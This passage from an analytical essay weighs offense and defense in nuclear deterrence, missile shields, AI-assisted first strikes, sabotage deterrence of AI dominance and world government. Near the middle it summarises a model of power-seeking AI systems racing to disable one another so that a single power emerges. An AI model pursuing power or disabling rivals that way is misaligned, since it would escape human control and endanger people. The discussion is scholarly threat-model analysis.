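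Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose an invader would accept a 1 per cent risk of losing its cities, while the government it wants to overthrow would accept a 20 per cent risk in order to survive. If that government takes a step that carries a 5 per cent risk, such as moving its missiles out of their shelters, the invader is better off withdrawing.

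Jervis and Van Evera treat nuclear weapons as an advantage for defenders because a country with a fairly small arsenal can hold off a conqueror that spends many times as much. Buterin has destruction rather than conquest in mind, and says nuclear weapons favour attack because they make cities easy to destroy. The protection against conquest also has limits. When both sides care intensely about the same thing, as they might over Taiwan, both may keep raising the risk of nuclear war rather than back down. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally lacks this protection altogether.

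### Why a missile shield can be dangerous

A missile shield can make a nuclear standoff less stable, even if it is built only for defence. Suppose two rivals have 400 single-warhead missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 50. If its rival attacks with everything, 350 warheads get through, and the shield protects hardly anyone. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of the rival's missiles, only 40 are left for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first, which gives the rival a reason to build more missiles, or to launch early in a crisis before it loses them.

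The 1972 treaty on missile defences was meant to prevent this, but the United States left it in 2002. Fearon thinks Russia developed Poseidon partly because it was worried about American defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a warhead across an ocean, out of reach of any missile defence.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile from any adversary, a project now called Golden Dome. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years, and that no system has shown it can intercept even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. Some experts therefore recommend a smaller shield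 that could stop attacks such as a "ragged retaliation", the response a country could manage after losing most of its missiles. A shield that could do this would make a first strike more tempting.

The programme's first aims are now much narrower than those in the original order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by states such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

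The general puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimates that a system that carried out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that more than 60 per cent of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. These could engage only ten targets at once, because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that a limited Russian or Chinese strike might involve a dozen missiles, and that North Korea may soon be able to launch twenty. Even these attacks could include more missiles than the interceptors in orbit can handle, and the other parts of the shield would have to stop the rest.

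Congress may be slow to fund Golden Dome. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported in November that a Republican-led committee had cut the administration's request. According to Minadeo (2026), in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, the programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed.

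A missile shield can alarm rivals long before it works, because they have to plan their forces years ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) concluded that the strategic effects of such a system are unclear, because they depend on what an adversary believes about the system and how the adversary responds.

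### Could AI make a first strike work?

A country that wants to escape retaliation could destroy its rival's weapons, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or intercept them in flight. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said they thought AI could help with each, but doubted that it would give any government enough confidence to attack.

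**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided without noticing each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and a navy can confuse the search by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines.

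A nearly perfect search would still leave a large risk. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is about 10 per cent. By Lamb and Grego's figures, a single Russian submarine could launch about 100 warheads.

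However, the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because a new kind of sensor that could find one might find them all. During parts of the Cold War, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union had other nuclear weapons to fall back on, but Britain relies on submarines alone and usually has only one on patrol.

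**Mobile launchers**, which are trucks that carry missiles, are easier for AI to find. Governments already collect more satellite images than analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, so photographs of them are easy to obtain. Software could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. Winter-Levy and Lalwani answer that the owner can hide the trucks under netting, drive them faster or build decoys, none of which requires advanced AI. Suppose there are 100 real launchers and 400 decoys, and the attacker's software recognises 90 per cent of the decoys but mistakes 2 per cent of the real launchers for decoys. The number of targets falls from 500 to 138, but the attacker misses two real launchers, which can still fire.

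Winter-Levy is least certain about command systems. AI will not help anyone destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but a cyberattack might delay an order to retaliate while other forces hunt for the missiles. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because the victim might notice and mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch retaliation automatically.

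**Interception** would improve with software that predicts a missile's path and tells warheads from decoys. But to train that software, the defender needs to know what the decoys look like, and a rival can disguise them or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy also expects a country facing a perfect missile defence to find other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in or releasing it from an underwater drone near a port.

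These arguments are strongest when each method is used alone. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could make large space systems cheap enough for an attacker to combine satellite surveillance, more accurate missiles and a shield. In the earlier example of a shield that stops 50 missiles, the attacker would have to destroy only 350 of 400, or 87.5 per cent, instead of all of them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also expects AI-assisted research to change the odds by the mid-2030s.

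Fearon mainly replies that nobody could test such an attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work the first time, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the other side. A president whose advisers claimed to have found every Chinese weapon would risk losing American cities if they were wrong. This is a good reason to expect caution, but a less cautious leader might accept a few losses. The United States has long tried to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists think the ability to limit damage gives a country little advantage when even a few warheads would be devastating.

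Much depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. A country that fills the ocean with sensors gives others years of warning, but one that suddenly gets much better at analysing data it already has may give none. Winter-Levy thinks governments would still need time to test a breakthrough and change their plans. He is more worried that frightened governments, trying to protect their weapons, might build more warheads, drive launchers faster, or let junior officers decide when to fire. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also an accident more likely.

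### Drones and the front line

AI might have a larger effect on wars fought without nuclear weapons, and the best evidence so far comes from Ukraine. Small drones watch the front there almost constantly, so soldiers and vehicles that leave cover risk a quick attack. This hurts an advancing army more than a defending one, because attackers have to cross open ground. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Ukraine hold back Russian advances. He guesses that advanced AI would also favour defenders in conventional war, by making weapons more accurate and targets easier to find.

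Drones have also helped an attacker, Azerbaijan, conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. But by the test Fearon applied to earlier wars, a victory shows little about the balance between attack and defence unless the two sides are well matched, and Azerbaijan had adopted drones sooner than its opponent. Ukraine is better evidence because both armies use drones in huge numbers. Even there, it is hard to measure how much drones slow an advance, because minefields, artillery and other factors slow it too.

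Drones can help soldiers hold a trench, but they can also make an airfield a thousand miles away harder to protect. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed long-range bombers. Some of those bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so cheap drones might threaten part of a country's ability to retaliate, though not its submarines at sea.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

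Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* for a world in which AI might overturn these balances. They expect AI to favour attackers in biology and against essential services, whose software is patched late or never. A web browser that updates every few weeks is much easier to defend. They therefore recommend letting technology spread freely when it favours defenders, and restricting it when it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

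To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments would treat advanced chips rather like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and have to report where chips went, and a chip could check its own location and stop working if smuggled abroad. AI companies would protect their models from theft and block dangerous requests. Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why such controls are harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to see many commercial and military secrets to tell them apart.

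Great powers would not accept such restrictions from one another, so *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence between them. It predicts that if one country seems about to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train a model. If that failed, they could hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually attack the building with missiles. Each country would expect this response, so none would try for dominance.

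MAIM would work because AI projects are easy to attack. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This reverses the usual claim about the offense-defense balance, because several powers can stay independent when none can protect its bid to rule the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests agreements against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 missile treaty, and recommends building them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

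But MAIM requires a country to attack before its rival has done it any harm, based on a guess about what the rival's AI will soon be able to do. Under nuclear deterrence, a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can wait until someone attacks it.

### Would the threats work?

The proposal depends on a chain of predictions. Delaney, of the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets them out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

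| Prediction | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It may fear a war, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its AI to safer sites |

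Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would restrain the United States. The result would be 39 per cent if each guess were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. Delaney also notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that neither country can see the other's AI research clearly enough, so a government might miss a real attempt at dominance or mistake ordinary research for one. A 5 per cent yearly chance of a false alarm that led to sabotage would mean a 40 per cent chance of at least one within ten years. Delaney adds that AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. He suggests that a country could use small attacks to show where its limits lie before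 using larger ones, but that works only if the victim reads them as warnings rather than as the start of a war.

If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect a country that falls behind in AI, that country has much less reason to sabotage the leader. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the same collection, warns that governments will act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not they are true, much as Europe's leaders in 1914 acted on the false belief that attackers had the advantage. Mueller also doubts that threats of retaliation would deter all sabotage, because a victim may not know who hacked a data centre or bribed an employee. He thinks China might prefer to let American companies build advanced AI first and then copy it.

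Researchers at RAND have suggested less aggressive ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever happens, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' new weapons. A country that can survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack early, as Britain had less reason than Austria after 1815. But making AI projects resilient conflicts with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to disrupt them easily.

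### How long a lead lasts

The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb, even with help from spies. An AI model is a file, so a thief could copy one in hours. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Rivals that are behind can also train their own models or use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the file for anyone to run or change.

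When AI spreads quickly, no single power is likely to stay far enough ahead to dominate the others, but defenders also have less time to prepare before small groups get the same abilities. A terrorist might need only one copy of a model, while a great power needs vast numbers of chips to run millions of copies. Delaney thinks a shortage of chips could leave China behind even if it had the best American models. AI could therefore spread too slowly to keep the great powers equal and still too quickly for defenders to prepare for terrorists.

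The value of a head start depends on how quickly people can put defences in place. Lohn and Jackson estimated that about half of affected computers get a software repair within 100 days. The table assumes that half of the remaining computers get the repair in each further 100 days, and compares this with the progress of Covid-19 vaccines after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Lag between the leader and open-weight models | Computers repaired by then | Vaccine progress by then |
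|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47% | Early trials |
| 6 months | 72% | Early trials |
| 1 year | 92% | First approvals, with few people vaccinated |
| 2 years | 99% | More than half of the world's people have had a dose |

A six-month lag would therefore give defenders time to repair most computers, but not nearly enough time for a new vaccine. Defences that people can install before anyone identifies a threat, such as air filters, don't depend on the lag in the same way.

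Defenders' head start also begins only when they can use the new model. If open-weight models trail by six months and a company keeps its best model to itself for the first four, everyone else has two months to prepare. Anthropic's early access scheme for Mythos avoided some of this delay. Sharing a model more widely helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more users from whom they might steal access.

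## Whether a unified world would be safer from the same weapons

A divided world may be dangerous but still safer than any available alternative. The third premise of the case for uniting is that a single authority would remove the danger from weapons that favour attackers. Judging this premise requires knowing which attackers would remain under such an authority and what people would risk to create it. People may also not get to choose whether to unite, because an advantage for attackers could reduce many powers to one.

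### Would many powers survive?

In *A Study of War* (1942), the political scientist Quincy Wright argued that a strong advantage for attackers produces empires and leaves fewer states. Ancient China fits this claim, because two hundred states became one as conquest grew easier. So does the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, where every war permanently eliminates one of the two states. If Wright was correct, a divided world in which conquest is easy will not stay divided.

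A computer model of history partly supports him. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated farming states and nomadic tribes across Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, horse cavalry spreads across the steppe from about 1000 BCE, and the nomads begin to extort wealth from nearby farming states. Those states respond by learning to supply armies over longer distances, and after 600 BCE they grow to the size of the Persian and Roman empires.

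Empires also break up in the same model. Once a state can no longer expand, its warrior class keeps growing until its members fight one another over what the state already has, and the state splits in two. In Bennett's simulation, most new states begin this way. A world state would have nowhere to expand, so if this mechanism still worked, the state would be under strain from the start. But modern elites can get rich without seizing land, so the mechanism may be much weaker now.

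Wright's claim also applies only to conquest. A weapon that can ruin a country without making it easier to occupy does little to help an empire expand, which may partly explain why the number of states has grown since 1945.

For AI, the length of the leader's head start may matter as much as the ease of attack. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems that both seek power. The leader starts preparing an attack as soon as it is capable of one. The laggard reaches the same stage later and starts preparing a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence ready, and fails against one that has. If *A* is the time needed to build the attack, *D* the time needed to build the defence and *L* the gap between the two systems, a single power results when

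A < L + D

Two of their examples, with the times read as days, end differently.

| | Gap (*L*) | Time to build the attack (*A*) | Time to build the defence (*D*) | Defence ready on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long gap** | 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 63 | One power |
| **Short gap** | 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 18 | Several powers |

In the long-gap case, the leader attacks on day 6, almost two months before its rival's defence is ready. Defence takes half as long to build as attack, but the leader would win even if defence took no time. In the short-gap case, the rival's defence is ready 12 days before the attack. These are average times, but allowing for a few days' variation hardly changes the results. The chance that a single power emerges is close to 100 per cent with the long gap and about 0.3 per cent with the short one.

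This counts against both halves of the original claim. Easy defence does not keep the world divided among many powers if one of them is far enough ahead. A small enough gap between them can keep it divided, but only if defences are quicker to build than the means of attack.

A leader that could win might still hold back. If it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if it puts its chance of success above 60 per cent. If failure would leave it only slightly worse off than not attacking, at 50, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. Having more rivals also discourages attack, because the leader has to beat them all. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five is only 33 per cent. A system that does not know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself first.

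Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker and keeping rivals unsure of their position. They are more hesitant about encouraging more AI projects. Having more projects would shorten the gaps, but it would also make it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking systems, or to find and shut down dangerous ones.

The model leaves out bargaining and treats every attack as a complete success or a complete failure, an assumption taken from computer security. A country that trails in AI may already have some defence in its nuclear missiles, so the model's race begins only when the leader can start work on disabling them. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also expects several AI powers rather than one, because greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and the leading developers are close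 together.

### Which attackers would remain?

Rival states are the most obvious attackers that unification would remove, but only if the new authority took their weapons. Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that a world government would have to own every nuclear weapon and be able to stop anyone from building more. Otherwise a nuclear-armed member could defy it, and the dispute would eventually end in war or the government's collapse. By this standard, a world parliament without an arsenal would leave its members as armed rivals.

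A world authority would deprive terrorists of their refuges in badly policed countries if its own police were competent everywhere. The surveillance Bostrom describes is meant to do this. One participant in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about his hypothesis, doubted that any familiar kind of government would use such powers to stop a plague without doing greater harm with them. Very good vaccines or protective equipment would also work, as the same person pointed out, and separate countries can buy both.

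Rebels might become more dangerous in a unified world. Unification turns wars between states into civil wars, which can be just as large. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 probably killed at least twenty million people inside a single empire. The early United States, Deudney's model for a union of states that restrain one another, ended in the deadliest war in American history when eleven members tried to leave. An ordinary country can let a region leave peacefully, as Czechoslovakia did in 1993, but a world authority that let a region escape inspection would give up the protection it was created to provide.

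Whether a unified world would be safer from insiders, such as the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters, depends on how many people have access to the weapons. If 10,000 people worldwide could misuse a catastrophic weapon, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be about 10 per cent. A world authority that closed most laboratories and cut the number of people to 1,000 would reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. But an insider who seized control of the authority would control the world's only serious armed force.

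The remaining danger is the world government itself. Craig reports Deudney's objection that hierarchical governments, like war, have threatened human survival, a danger Deudney calls "death by state". If a world state turned on its subjects, they would have nowhere to flee and no foreign army to rescue them. Deudney's own solution is a world government built without the means of repression. This would be possible because it would have no foreign enemies and so would need no army to fight them.

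Two readers of the economics website Econlib (2005) argued over much the same idea. One said that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. The other answered that a would-be despot in a world federation would lack the foreign enemy that despots usually need as an excuse for taking extra powers.

Deudney's plan for a lightly armed union would be hardest to sustain where attack is easy, which is also where the need for a union is greatest. Terrorists and rebels would still have access to the weapons that made unification seem necessary, so the authority would need strong police and perhaps an army to deal with them.

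### The costs of uniting

Creating a world government could do more harm than the result was worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces this argument to Rousseau, and it applies most clearly to unification by force. A country that seems about to dominate the rest gives them a reason to attack while they still can, and *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of such attacks to deter anyone from trying. Napoleon and Hitler made the last two attempts to dominate Europe by conquest, and both failed after millions had been killed. An attempt by a power with a decisive lead in AI might be quicker and less bloody, but only if its leaders were right about their lead.

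A peaceful union would avoid that war but could still become a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan set out the best-known version of this worry in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, and quoted parts of it on Econlib. He starts by noting that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies after twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became more normal and more open to markets after Mao. In both countries, the dictator's successors were less committed to his methods.

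A totalitarian regime that wants to last must choose its successors carefully and keep them from doubting the system. The surest way is to shut out foreign ideas, but a closed country falls behind rivals that stay open, and may then lose a war or look like a failure. So while free countries exist, a totalitarian one has to let in influences that may undermine its next generation of leaders. A worldwide regime would not face this choice. Caplan therefore sees the greatest political danger in any movement toward world government. He sees the greatest technological danger in anything that solves the problem of succession, which would presumably include a treatment that kept a dictator alive for centuries.

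On Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He also fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could be used to justify creating one, though he says he has never lost sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a truly perpetual regime much lower than 5 per cent.

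His figure covers futures in which the world never unites, so the chance of lasting tyranny in a united world must be higher. If the chance of unification in that time were one in four, for example, 5 per cent overall would mean 20 per cent once the world had united. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy estimated that a united world would have far less than a 50 per cent chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two. That estimate is about whether such a regime would arise, not whether it would last a thousand years.

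Caplan's mechanism is persuasive about regimes that are already totalitarian, because his examples show that outside pressure helped to end or soften them. It is less informative about how often a democratic world federation would become totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* offers some reasons to worry that one might. People unhappy with a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and voters who already know little about national politics would probably know even less about a world government.

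Unification would also remove rival states that might continue a project after one government ended it. In the 1430s the Ming court ended China's voyages to the Indian Ocean, and no other Chinese state could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, got money from Spain after Portugal turned him down. In a unified world, one committee could mistakenly ban a vaccine technology everywhere.

But advocates of unification want this same feature for dangerous research. Suppose that a single authority has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging any field, and so does each of five independent powers. If the field is useful, the authority has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly stopping it, while the chance that all five powers stop it is only 0.03 per cent. If the field is catastrophic, the authority still has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly allowing it, but the chance that at least one of the five allows it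 is 67 per cent. Division therefore protects useful research but makes catastrophic research harder to stop, though both effects are smaller in practice because real governments copy one another's decisions.

### An illustration with numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AI powers would on balance be safer for humanity than one, but they concede that a single gamble on one power might be the better choice if conflict among several persisted. The choice is between the danger of conflict, which recurs every year, and the danger of relying on one power, which people mostly face once.

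Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that a divided world has a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that unification carries a one-off 20 per cent risk of permanent ruin, through a war over supremacy or a lasting tyranny, and then reduces the yearly risk to either 0.1 or 0.16 per cent. The table gives the total chance of disaster.

| | Divided world | Unified, half the yearly risk left | Unified, four fifths left |
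|---|---|---|---|
| **After 100 years** | 18% | 28% | 32% |
| **After 500 years** | 63% | 51.5% | 64% |
| **After 500 years, if the yearly risk halves each century** | 32% | 34% | 41% |

If unification carries a one-off risk of 20 per cent, it has to remove about 22 per cent of the yearly risk to break even over five centuries. It is clearly worthwhile if it removes half of the yearly risk and slightly harmful if it removes only a fifth. It therefore matters a great deal which attackers would remain. A world authority might remove well over half of the danger if most of it comes from war between states. But if most of it comes from small groups with engineered diseases, an authority that ended war but policed no better than present governments might remove very little.

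Whether unification is safer also depends on the period considered. Even when it removes half of the yearly risk, it takes about 220 years to make up for the initial gamble. People who care mainly about their children and grandchildren could reasonably reject unification, even if someone concerned with the next thousand years would accept it.

The case for unification is weakest in the last row. If better defences or calmer politics gradually make a divided world safer, unification would remove less recurring danger, but its one-off risk would be no smaller. If the danger were concentrated in the next few decades, the gain would depend on whether the world could unite before most of the danger had passed.

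The table treats every disaster as equally bad, which favours unification. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of its people, but the one-off risk is of a disaster that is by definition permanent. If permanent ruin is twice as bad as a recoverable catastrophe, the 20 per cent should count roughly twice.

### Inspection treaties and shared monopolies

Governments have options between complete independence and a world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes scholars who envision a formal world state and others who argue for something much looser. Under the looser arrangements, governments would keep most of their power and share control only over particular weapons.

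The United States considered such a plan when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Craig writes that the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed international inspection, central regulation of atomic energy and a gradual transfer of American materials and knowledge to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, many of them Western, while the Americans kept their bombs. Stalin would never have accepted this. News of Soviet atomic spying then persuaded President Truman and his advisers that even this plan was too risky for America.

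Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present a proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made its terms stricter. The United States would hand over nothing until inspections were fully in place, and no country could veto Security Council action against a violator. The Soviet Union already had an atomic project, as both governments knew, so agreeing would have exposed it to punishment that Stalin could not block.

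The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be enough. Craig concludes that states will give up nuclear weapons only to an authority strong enough to make cheating impossible, but will refuse any authority that one of them dominates. He thinks Deudney's system of mutual restraint would fail because countries such as Russia and China would see it as American rule.

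This is a strong argument against complete disarmament by treaty, but a weaker one against more limited agreements. How sure a country must be that its rival is complying depends on what the rival could gain by cheating. If two rivals agreed to destroy all their bombs and one secretly kept ten, it could threaten the other's cities without fear of retaliation. If each openly kept 200 that could survive an attack, ten hidden ones would make little difference. The superpowers later signed several treaties of this kind, and none required a world government.

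By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Yet international investigators found that Syria had used nerve gas in 2017, after joining the treaty and supposedly giving up its stocks. Other countries could survive that breach, but they might not survive a similar one involving a disease that spread around the world. A treaty on biological weapons would therefore need much better inspection, or good defences as a backup.

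In a shared monopoly, a few powers keep a weapon and together deny it to everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes close to this. It recognises five nuclear powers, and its other members accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Four more countries now have nuclear weapons, but the weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared in the 1960s. The proposal for the United States and China to control the most powerful AI together follows the same pattern, though a stolen AI model is far easier to copy than a bomb.

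Such a monopoly would reduce the number of possible attackers without removing every rival. Even two independent powers could be enough for Caplan's argument, as long as each had to keep up with the other and people in each could see how the other lived. The arrangement would be less reassuring if the two agreed to protect each other's rulers, and it would collapse if one found a way to disarm the other. Smaller countries might see it as rule by two conquerors.

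Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, a partial arrangement could be about as safe as a world state, or safer, even if it removed less of the yearly risk. If a set of treaties carried a one-off risk of 2 per cent and removed a quarter of the yearly risk, the total chance of disaster after 500 years would be about 54 per cent, close to the 51.5 per cent for the more successful version of unification. After 100 years it would be about 16 per cent, lower than for a divided world without treaties and much lower than for a unified one. These figures assume that the treaties last for five centuries, and few treaties have lasted nearly that long.
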